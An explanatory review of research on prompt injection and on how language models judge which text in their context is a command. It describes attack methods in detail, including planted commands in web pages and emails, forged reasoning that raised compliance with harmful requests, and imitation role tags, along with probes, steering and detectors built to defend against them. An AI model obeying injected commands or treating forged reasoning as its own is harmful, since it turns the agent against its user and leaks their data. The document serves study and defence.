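# How language models decide which text in their context is a command

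## How a language model receives instructions, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text so far. Companies use these models to build assistants, and also agents, in which the model can use tools such as a browser, a mail program or a command line. An agent reads text from several parties, including the company that runs it, the person who uses it, and whoever wrote the web pages and emails it opens. Only some of this text should count as a command. A prompt injection is text from a low-authority source intended to make the model follow a command it should not follow.

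Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a typical case in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Their agent can run commands on a computer that holds a file of secrets. A user asks it to summarise a web page, which contains a sentence made to look like a request from the user to upload the file to a remote server. The agent should only summarise the page, and the attack succeeds if it uploads the file.

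### One sequence, several sources

Software joins the developer's rules, the conversation so far, the user's request and the web page into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the same layers of the network process all of it. A database can keep a query separate from the data it runs on, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*.

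Special tokens called role tags mark where each source's text begins and ends in a language model's input, and the label they give that text is its role. Ye and colleagues work with five roles: system (the developer's rules), user, assistant (the model's replies), the model's own reasoning, and tool output, which includes web pages. The provider's software writes the tags, so someone who plants a sentence in a web page controls words between the tool tags but normally can't control the tags themselves.

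The roles have an intended order of authority, called the instruction hierarchy: system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. A model may use information from a web page, such as a price, in its answer, but it is not supposed to treat text on the page as a command. Companies train models to follow this hierarchy, but the architecture does not enforce it, so how well a model follows it has to be tested.

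Even a model that read every tag correctly could not tell from the tags alone who wrote the text, because a tag marks only the channel the text came through. When someone pastes a stranger's email into a chat, the stranger's words appear inside the user tags. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the model following instructions inside pasted text as a problem developers may encounter, and suggests marking such text as pasted.

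An injection is direct when the user tries to override the system's rules, and indirect when the injected command is in content that the model reads while doing something else, as in the web page case. Indirect injection worries companies more as agents spread, because the attacker needs no access to the victim. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. If an attacker sends it to a thousand inboxes, it threatens every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

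A model can read an injected command without obeying it. Gupta and Tembey counted an attack as successful only if the response carried out the attacker's request in some material way. Responses that quoted, translated, warned about or refused the command did not count. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass a test of this kind.

### How often the attacks still work

Current models resist most injections, but their resistance depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The most comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote in public competitions, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the figures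 are 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another company in that comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after that card, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones.

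Comparisons between companies need some care because Anthropic's models ran without their injection-specific safeguards, while other companies' models ran on public services that may include some. On the other hand, a filter for cybersecurity and biology topics diverted 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This seems to have made little difference, since attacks succeeded about equally rarely on both models.

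A fixed list of known attacks also flatters a model that has learned to resist that list. For coding agents, Anthropic therefore used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained against earlier Claude models on 40 test scenarios. It then ran against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The results look much worse:

| Model (with reasoning on) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with detectors on | Scenarios with detectors on |
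| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The detectors inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected command. They cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from roughly 740 in 8,000 attempts to about 160, yet the attacker still got through at least once in almost half of the scenarios. The test favours the attacker, who in real life seldom knows the target's set-up or gets 200 tries unnoticed. Sonnet 5, the cheaper model, did far better than Fable 5.1, so general capability alone does not make a model resistant.

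Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

None of these rates explains why a model resists or obeys. Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist the command to upload the secrets file. It might register that the sentence came from a web page, in which case it should ignore any command there, however the attacker words it. Or it might have learned to refuse requests for secrets files after seeing many of them in training, in which case a new kind of request could succeed. The refusal looks the same either way. Failures are just as ambiguous, because a model that obeys may have mistaken the source of the command, or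 represented it correctly and obeyed anyway. To separate these cases, researchers examine the computation between input and output.

### Tools for looking inside

**Hidden states and layers.** A model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds information to the vector, partly from the token itself and partly from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. At the first layer, the hidden state for "send" reflects little more than the word. At later layers, it can also reflect that "send" opens a request, that the request concerns a file, and perhaps that the request is inside a web page. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

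**Linear probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They collect hidden states h for which they know the answer, for example from pages with and without an injected command, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score

w·h + b

comes out positive for one group and negative for the other. Take a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the probe puts this page among the injected ones. A standard function turns the score into a probability, here about 0.67. With more than two classes, such as the five roles, the probe has one set of weights for each class. The detector PIShield works on this principle: it reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one chosen layer, before the model has written anything.

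**Attention weights.** Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a match score with that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Match scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes information from the tokens in these proportions. Researchers can add up the weight that the prompt's last token gives to the user's request and compare it with the weight on the web page. If the request's share drops from 0.6 to 0.2 once the page contains an injected command, the head has shifted towards the page. The weights show which tokens a head draws from, but not what information it took from them or what later layers did with it.

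In **activation patching**, researchers change a hidden state and measure the effect on the model's output. They run the model once on a page with an injected upload command, which it obeys, and once on the same page with a harmless sentence in the command's place. Then they repeat the first run but replace one hidden state, such as the last token's at layer 15, with its counterpart from the second run. If the probability that the model begins an upload falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the original hidden state carried information that obedience depended on. If the probability stays at 0.8, the relevant information took another path or had not yet reached that point. Repeating the swap across layers and tokens shows which hidden states affect the outcome.

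**Steering** adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to a hidden state h during generation, so that h becomes h + αv. The direction is often the average hidden state of one kind of text minus that of another. For example, researchers could subtract the average for text in tool tags from the average for the same text in user tags, add the difference to the hidden states of a web page's tokens, and check whether the model obeys the page more often. A large enough addition in almost any direction disrupts a model, so a careful experiment also includes random directions of the same length.

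**AUROC.** Most studies report how well a score separates two groups as the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three injected pages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean pages 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The page at 0.9 scores above all three clean pages, and the pages at 0.7 and 0.4 each score above two. The injected page therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Gupta and Tembey adapted five internal signals to one set of 2,000 attacks and 1,000 clean prompts, and on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.836.

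A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are. For example, a detector might catch 90% of injected pages and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If one page in a thousand contains an injection, then among 100,000 pages it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

### Reading a property is not the same as finding its use

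Probes and attention weights let researchers observe a model without changing it, so these methods alone can't show whether the model uses the information they find. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both equal 1 when the page contains an injected command and 0 otherwise, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second number will be right every time, even though overwriting that number wouldn't change the model's behaviour.

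The probe may also have learned a different property from the one its designers intended. In ordinary conversations, text inside user tags also tends to resemble a user's writing, with questions and requests, so a probe that seems to detect the tag might be detecting the style. Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this by training their probe on identical passages inside each of the five kinds of tag. A similar problem arises if the injected pages in a training set are longer than the clean ones or come from a different collection.

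Patching and steering give better evidence that the model uses a property, because researchers change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output. But a patch may transfer several properties at once, and steering may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. The most convincing studies combine the methods by reading a property, changing it, and checking that behaviour changes as their explanation predicts while other abilities stay intact.

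### AgentDojo and the four views

Many experiments on agents use AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank, an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, and a travel agency, with 97 user tasks by VentureBeat's count. Each attack test pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill in a file that also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. Software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker got the money and also whether the bill was paid, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

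The suite's age and fixed design are drawbacks. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark cited by Gupta and Tembey, defences that had looked effective in fixed tests also blocked helpful instructions from outside sources.

Researchers who use these tools disagree about what goes wrong when a model obeys an injected command. Their explanations fall into four views:

- Models judge authority by how text sounds, so a command in a web page that sounds like the user gains the user's authority whatever its tag.
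- Models register the injected command in their hidden states but often fail to turn that into a refusal or any other safe action.
- Commands compete for attention, and the model obeys the injected one when it draws attention away from the user's request.
- No wording is a command in itself, so a model goes wrong when it misjudges how a piece of text relates to the task and the setting in which it appears.

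## The view that models judge authority by how text sounds

Ye and colleagues argue that a model usually obeys an injected command because it has mistaken the command's source, an error they call role confusion. In their account, role tags contribute little to how a model represents who wrote a passage. The model infers the author mainly from cues that anyone can imitate, such as vocabulary, sentence structure or a plain statement that the user wrote what follows. Text that imitates a role therefore gains that role's authority.

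Earlier studies had moved instructions from system tags to user tags and found that the output often stayed the same. This could happen whether or not the model registered the change, so behaviour alone could not establish that models judge authority by how text sounds. Ye and colleagues therefore built a probe that estimates which role a model's hidden states resemble at each token.

### How a role probe works

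To keep the probe from learning style instead of tags, Ye and colleagues collected 250 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in a different role's tags, which gave 1,250 sequences. The five versions of a passage contain the same words, so any consistent difference between them must come from the tags.

They ran the model on these sequences and kept the hidden states of the passages, leaving out the tag tokens. At each layer they fitted a linear classifier with a set of weights w and a constant b for each role. For a hidden state h, it gives role r the probability

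P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles. Suppose a token scores 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for the other three roles. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7, 1, 1 and 1, so the probe puts 78% on reasoning and 11% on user. The probability for the user role is the token's Userness. The one for reasoning is its CoTness, after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning. Toolness and Systemness follow the same pattern. Most of the published readings come from a middle layer.

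In many models the final reply always follows a block of reasoning, so a probe could also learn to detect how far a passage is from the start of the text instead of detecting the assistant role. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler text inside the reasoning block and matching filler before the passages for the other roles. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on held-out web text and could identify the roles in real conversations, a kind of text not used in its training.

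### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's replies averaged 3% and 5%. Ye and colleagues then removed every tag. The reasoning still averaged 83%, though a probe that responded only to the effect of tags should have lost the signal. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, including the reasoning and replies. The reasoning still had 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

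An agent faces a different mismatch, a command that sounds like the user inside a tool result. For that case they took 200 real conversations, measured the Userness of the users' messages under the correct tags, and measured it again with everything inside tool tags. They did this on four models:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
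| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tags determined these readings, Userness in tool tags would be near zero and Toolness near 100%. The effect was even stronger for the models' own replies, which still had 85% to 98% of the probability on "assistant" inside tool tags. Style outweighed the tags from the early layers to the late ones.

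Changing the tags still raises Toolness in all four models, and percentages near 100 understate such shifts because large and very large leads in score both produce values close to 100. Taken at face value, the averages for gpt-oss-20b mean that the odds in favour of "user" fell from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The readings in real attacks are also less lopsided than those in the table. Across 100 attacks on an agent, the injected commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

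### Changing the cue to change the outcome

To connect these readings with obedience, Ye and colleagues imitated a model's own reasoning, the text it has most reason to trust. They had another model write a passage in the target's reasoning style that concluded a harmful request was allowed, and they put this passage in the user's message. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time without the passage and about 60% of the time with it. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). This is hard to explain if the models were evaluating the passage as someone else's argument.

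The style mattered a great deal. When the researchers had the forged reasoning reworded in plain prose, with the argument intact, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b they also changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
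| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| Clipped sentences turned into normal prose | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewording | 20% | 10% |

The values in the two columns fall together, as role confusion predicts. The same paper elsewhere reports a success rate above 80% for unaltered forgeries on this model, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the absolute values. Some cues are as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, the reasoning starts straight after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and becomes a different token from "The" in mid-text. Only the version without the space strongly raises CoTness.

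Ye and colleagues then pooled the forged passages with their reworded versions, 626 attempts in all, and grouped them by CoTness. The model complied in 9% of the attempts in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

Rewording works as a test for reasoning because reasoning has a recognisable style in these models. Users write in many different styles, so for agents the researchers kept the command word for word the same and varied the text around it. They wrote 212 frames. Some stated that the command came from the user, a tool or the assistant, while others imitated the chat formats of other models or gave no hint of a source. Frames that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness, even though the researchers applied the probe only to the command. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the agent uploaded the secrets file 2% of the time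 in the lowest Userness group and 70% in the highest.

Frames that name the user might be better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role each frame declared. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.0 and a standard error of 1.3. Among frames that declare the same role, an increase in Userness from 0.2 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of success by about 11 (e^2.4).

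Role confusion can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Claude writes something in its own reply that sounds like a user's command, then treats it in later turns as the user's permission.

### Position and system text

System prompts tend to have less influence on a model as they get longer. Ye and colleagues suspected that models recognize system text by its position, much as they recognize text in other roles by its style. They stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Systemness was close to 100% for the untagged text at the start and fell almost steadily after that. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. The probe could not have learned this pattern from its own training, where position carried no information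 about role. The pattern probably comes from the model's training, in which system text comes first.

A further test used 160 pairs of conflicting system and user instructions. The balance of Systemness and Userness predicted which instruction the model followed (AUROC 0.74) better than token count alone did (AUROC 0.59).

The position readings come from one model, and behaviour in other families doesn't fit them. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while varying each instruction's position and role. If models give early text the system's authority, an operator's policy at the start of the system message should beat a later line. The policy usually did so on the two gpt-oss models when they acted at all, but it lost most of the time on all 12 Qwen models, with reasoning on or off.

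Two other results from Laddha and colleagues complicate the view that tags have nearly no effect. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time. Placing them in separate messages cut that share by 20 to 61 percentage points, so models do respond to message boundaries. In tasks about calling tools or writing files, a policy in the real system message won less often than the same text in a user message with a written label, in every model and setting. A written label can evidently have a strong effect, as Ye and colleagues would expect, although the labelled text also gained the real user tags, which may have helped it.

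### One feature or two that overlap

Ye and colleagues conclude from the tomato conversation that text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning activate a single feature in the model, rather than two separate ones. The probe can't establish this, because it may miss a difference between the two. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, with a reasoning tag adding (2, 0) and reasoning style adding (2, 5). Style never varies in the probe's training data, so the second number doesn't help distinguish the tags, and the probe learns to read only the first. It will then score tagged text and styled text alike, even though the second number distinguishes them and later layers could use it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they describe the features as the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

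If the model has only a single feature, it has lost information about the text's true source, and no later layer can recover it. If it has two overlapping features, that information may still be there, and the problem would be in how later layers use it.

There is some evidence that models retain the information in role tags. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models see exactly the same reasoning step, which contains an arithmetic mistake, under different role tags. Changing only the tag changes whether they point out the mistake, so the tag affects behaviour in at least one task where the style stays constant. This doesn't show whether tag or style has more influence when the two conflict, and the readings from Ye and colleagues are still the more direct evidence on that question.

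### Imitation markers and newer models

Style is only part of how models judge authority. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, distinguish cues in the content of a message from cues in its structure. An attacker can't insert a real role tag but can type characters that look like one, which the software splits into ordinary tokens. A model could identify a role by the content, by the nearest thing that looks like a tag, or by genuine tags only. All three rules give the right answer on normal conversations, so normal training gives a model little reason to learn the secure one, which is to trust only genuine tags. The researchers also prove that a network with just two layers can follow any of these rules, depending on its weights.

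To find out which cues models use, researchers quoted a few words from a conversation and asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, the words came from a real message with a different role, which the researchers had merged into that message. In the other, the messages held random web text, which gives no hint of a role, with imitation tags around it. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made errors on misleading content but failed on the imitation tags. GPT-5.4 made errors on misleading content more often than on tags. The wording of the question affected the results, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the models clearly rely on different cues.

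Attacks that combine both cues worked on every model Edelman and colleagues tested. In AgentDojo's office tasks, they first measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user asked for it, because the source of the request doesn't explain a refusal in that case. GPT-5.4 carried out the task 49.8% of the time when the user asked and 47.8% of the time when the command was injected. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio, obeying the injected command 63% as often as the user.

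These rates are very different from the ones Anthropic reported for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's attacks. This set-up favored the attacker because it passed the injected text to the model unaltered. With AgentDojo's default formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on Opus 5. It worked on Opus 5 again, at 84% of the user's rate, after the researchers changed the tools' output format and adapted the attack.

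This is strong support for the claim that models obey because they mistake the source, since a model that knew the command came from a web page should not follow it about as often as a request from its user. The evidence comes from frontier models that no one outside the companies can probe. Tests of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, gave more direct evidence. When asked who had sent a passage, these models misattributed part of a tool result only when it came from an injection that had fooled them. The case for emphasizing style is weaker, because a model can ignore how a text sounds and still trust an imitation tag.

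The probe readings cover a narrower range. Ye and colleagues probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the three-condition test, the two large sets of attack attempts and the position result all come from gpt-oss-20b. That model is convenient to probe because, according to Ye and colleagues, it separates all the roles unusually well along straight lines in its hidden states, while in other models reasoning often lacks a clear direction of its own.

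Probes built on their recipe also gave weaker readings on the two open models that Edelman and colleagues used for their role-probe detector, where probes trained on whole conversations of random tokens worked much better. Gupta and Tembey trained role probes on two further models and found that Systemness separated obeyed injections from clean prompts better than it separated ignored injections from clean prompts, which gives the view some support.

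### Whether confusion causes obedience

The rise from 9% to 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 626 attempts mix two kinds of text. Forged reasoning has high CoTness and usually succeeds, while the reworded versions have low CoTness and usually fail. Pooling them produces a steep rise even if CoTness doesn't predict success within either kind. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, repeated the work with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. His main results agreed in direction with the original ones, but CoTness no longer predicted success once he held the style fixed. He used only 16 harmful requests, so he could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

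Mogford also tried to change the probe's reading without changing the text. He steered the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction until reworded passages measured about 93% CoTness. They still succeeded only 25% of the time, while forged passages with the same reading succeeded 75% of the time. This result can't settle whether CoTness causes obedience, because a control showed that his method was too weak to change the model's decision. For the control, he steered along the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks the model had refused, which should have changed obedience if any direction could. Steering towards refusal lowered success from 75% to 62%, but steering towards compliance also lowered it, from 25% to 19%.

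When Mogford used activation patching to replace the hidden states of a forged passage with those of its reworded version, the forgery's success rate dropped from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. He also found that about 95% of the difference between the two versions lies outside the directions the role probe uses. He takes this as a hint that something other than role drives obedience, but rewording changes many things about a text at once, so most of the difference would lie outside those directions whether or not role drives obedience.

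A direction that is good for detecting a property can be poor for changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows this in steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with conflicting instructions. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases raised the main behavioural score from 0.132 to only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 0.530. If steering along a role probe's direction fails to change behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence against role confusion.

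Ye accepted much of this in a reply under Mogford's post. He wrote that the probe's directions measure the role feature downstream and are not the vector that drives behaviour. His steering experiments had looked good at first but did not hold up. He bases the causal claim on a method from economics. When researchers can't control a suspected cause, they vary something that influences it, called an instrument, and check whether the outcome changes too. In the agent experiment, the instrument is the frame around a fixed command. Userness is measured before compliance, so compliance can't have caused it. To explain both, a hidden third factor would have to vary with the real tags, respond to a written claim about the source, and influence compliance. Ye argues that anything that does all three is role identity or a component of it.

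The argument is weakest in assuming, as every instrument requires, that the frame affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. A frame can easily do more than suggest a source. Presenting the command as an entry in a tool's log may make it look like a record of something already done, and imitating the end of the tool result may simply make the command stand out from the page. The hidden factor also need not be about who is speaking. A representation of "this is something to carry out" would plausibly grow stronger inside user tags and after a written claim that the user is speaking, and it would come before compliance. A model could have this representation while still identifying the source correctly. The argument still holds if that representation counts as a component of role identity, but then it no longer shows that the model was mistaken about the source.

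The agent experiment still makes it more likely than not that role confusion has a causal effect. The command was the same in every frame, but Userness changed with the frame, and Userness predicted success among frames that declared the same role.

### Perceiving the role or memorising the attack

According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist an injection only by perceiving the command's role or by recognising a kind of attack it saw in training. They take this distinction from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who asked in *The Illusion of Role Separation* whether defensive training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers. Only perceiving roles would protect against new attacks. Skilled human attackers have reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, so Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on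 memorisation.

They add that memorisation does harm even when it works. If a model can't distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation, it can protect itself only by relying less on all reasoning, including its own, and its written reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do. This may already be happening. Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently by detecting that it doesn't sound like their own.

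That defence falls between the two categories. It can work on forgeries the model has never seen, so it is more than a list of known attacks, but it still relies on style. Edelman and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on new attacks of that type but stayed at 0% against imitations of Qwen's own tags. The training had taught the model something general, but not to go by the real tags.

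A model might also refuse a command because it is irrelevant to the task. Uploading a file of secrets, for example, has nothing to do with summarising a web page, whoever asks for it. A model that refused on this basis could resist attacks unlike any in its training without identifying their author, but it would still be vulnerable to injected commands that look like a natural part of the task.

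## The view that models register an injected command but fail to act on it

Ye and colleagues treat obedience to an injected command as a failure of perception, in which the model mistakes the command for one from the user. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) place the failure after perception. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, they found that a model's hidden states strongly indicate that an injected command has just arrived, even in models that often go on to obey it. They call this mismatch the knowledge–action gap.

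The two explanations call for different fixes. A model that mistakes the source of a command needs a better representation of roles, while one that already registers the injected command needs training or outside help to act safely on that information.

### The exposure probe

Dong and colleagues ran eight open models on AgentDojo, ranging from Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, to Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. Combining AgentDojo's four environments with four system prompts and six wordings of the attack gave 92 usable settings. Seven of the models completed about 61,000 runs each, but Kimi-K3 covered only 24 of the settings because of the computing power it required.

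At every point where the agent was about to respond, the researchers recorded whether the latest tool result contained an injected command. This label captures exposure and ignores obedience. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned email, takes no notice of the command in it, and then opens a clean calendar. The turn after the email counts as positive and the turn after the calendar as negative. (When they trained probes on the attack's eventual success instead, the probes were less accurate.)

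The researchers then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the boundary where the model's turn begins, before the model had written anything. The training data came from eight settings in the Slack and office environments. The strictest test used 16 settings from the bank and travel agency environments, with attack wording and a system prompt that were also new to the probe. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC on this test was between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The smallest model had the highest score, so the signal doesn't require a large model.

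The probe also needs little training. On Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909. On the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, a probe trained on a single setting reached 0.944. A probe trained on English runs scored 0.940 on a Chinese translation of AgentDojo. The probes also kept working when the researchers adapted the attacks, but the researchers did not adapt them to the probe itself.

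The signal exists even before post-training, when companies teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.964 and 0.945. Dong and colleagues conclude that models acquire the information while learning to predict text, and that post-training often fails to connect it to behaviour.

The base-model result also limits what "knowledge" can mean here. A base model has had little or no training in whom to obey, but registering that a bank statement suddenly turns into a set of orders helps it predict the next words. The probe may be detecting only that shift in the text.

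Two things make the headline scores look better than they are. First, the researchers picked each best layer by its score on the test settings themselves. This hardly matters for Qwen3-8B, where the average over all layers was about 0.95, but for Qwen3.5-9B the average was only 0.72 to 0.84, depending on which token near the boundary the probe read. Second, a probe can score well without detecting the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length alone give 0.91 to 0.98 on tests of this kind. However, standard probes still rank an attack above the same conversation without it (median AUROC 0.87).

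### Recognising the risk and acting anyway

On Qwen3-8B the exposure probe had an AUROC of 0.976, yet attacks succeeded in 24.1% of the runs in which the model read an injected command. To find out what happens between exposure and outcome, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns from this model's runs in difficult bank and travel settings. The probe had flagged each of these turns, which all followed an injected command. GPT-5.4 then judged the model's written reasoning and its next action without seeing how the run ended.

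In 298 turns (47.0%), the model recognised a risk while reasoning but took no effective defensive step. These include turns in which it went ahead with the attacker's task. In 196 turns (30.9%), the reasoning contained no mention of a risk. In the remaining 140 (22.1%), the model recognised the risk and acted safely.

These figures come from the model that attackers hijacked most often, in settings chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show how common the gap is in general. An undefended turn also doesn't always end in a hijacking. About 130 of the 140 safe turns came from runs where the attack eventually failed, and they made up just under half of the judged turns in those runs, so roughly 140 of the other 494 turns also came from failed attacks.

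A bigger problem for the argument is that "recognised a risk" is a loose category. If the model's reasoning mentioned either an injection or a conflict with the user's task, the judge could not say that the model never considered the risk. Three of the six attack wordings present the command as a message from the user, signed "Emma Johnson", the user's name in the system prompt. A model might notice that this message conflicts with the original request, decide that Emma has changed her mind, and comply. The judge could plausibly count that as a recognised risk, even though it would be a clear case of role confusion.

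Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. While Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, was reading search results that contained a prompt injection, the patterns for "injection" and "fake" were active. Gupta and Tembey note that the model did not mention this in its output. This single example is evidence that the model recognized the injection, but it does not show that the model then obeyed it.

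A similar gap appears outside security. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks cases, while the detection rate depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous. A more basic difference, which also applies to exposure probes, is that the classifier learned from labelled examples which numbers in the hidden state to combine. The model's later layers had no such labels, so they may be unable to use the information the classifier finds.

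### A reminder triggered by the probe

Dong and colleagues tried to close the gap by having their software insert a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning, written in the first person as if by the model. The passage says that the model has just seen untrusted tool content that may contain an injected side task, that it must not carry out any task from that content, and that it will return to the user's original request. The software inserts the passage when the probe's estimated probability of exposure is above 0.5, and keeps doing so for the next three turns.

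The experiment covered six models on the eight hardest settings from the bank and travel environments. Separate runs without attacks measured the effect on ordinary work. The experiment also included a version that inserts the reminder at every turn, regardless of the probe's output. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, no reminder | Triggered by probe | At every turn | Ordinary tasks done, no reminder | Triggered by probe | At every turn |
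| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 65.6 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.1 |

The triggered reminder works very well as a defence. It changed ordinary task completion by between −5.6 and +3.5 percentage points, and with 291 runs per model, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The probe helps by keeping the reminder out of harmless turns, where reminders make models too cautious to finish their work. It adds almost nothing to stopping the attacks, since a reminder at every turn stops them about equally well.

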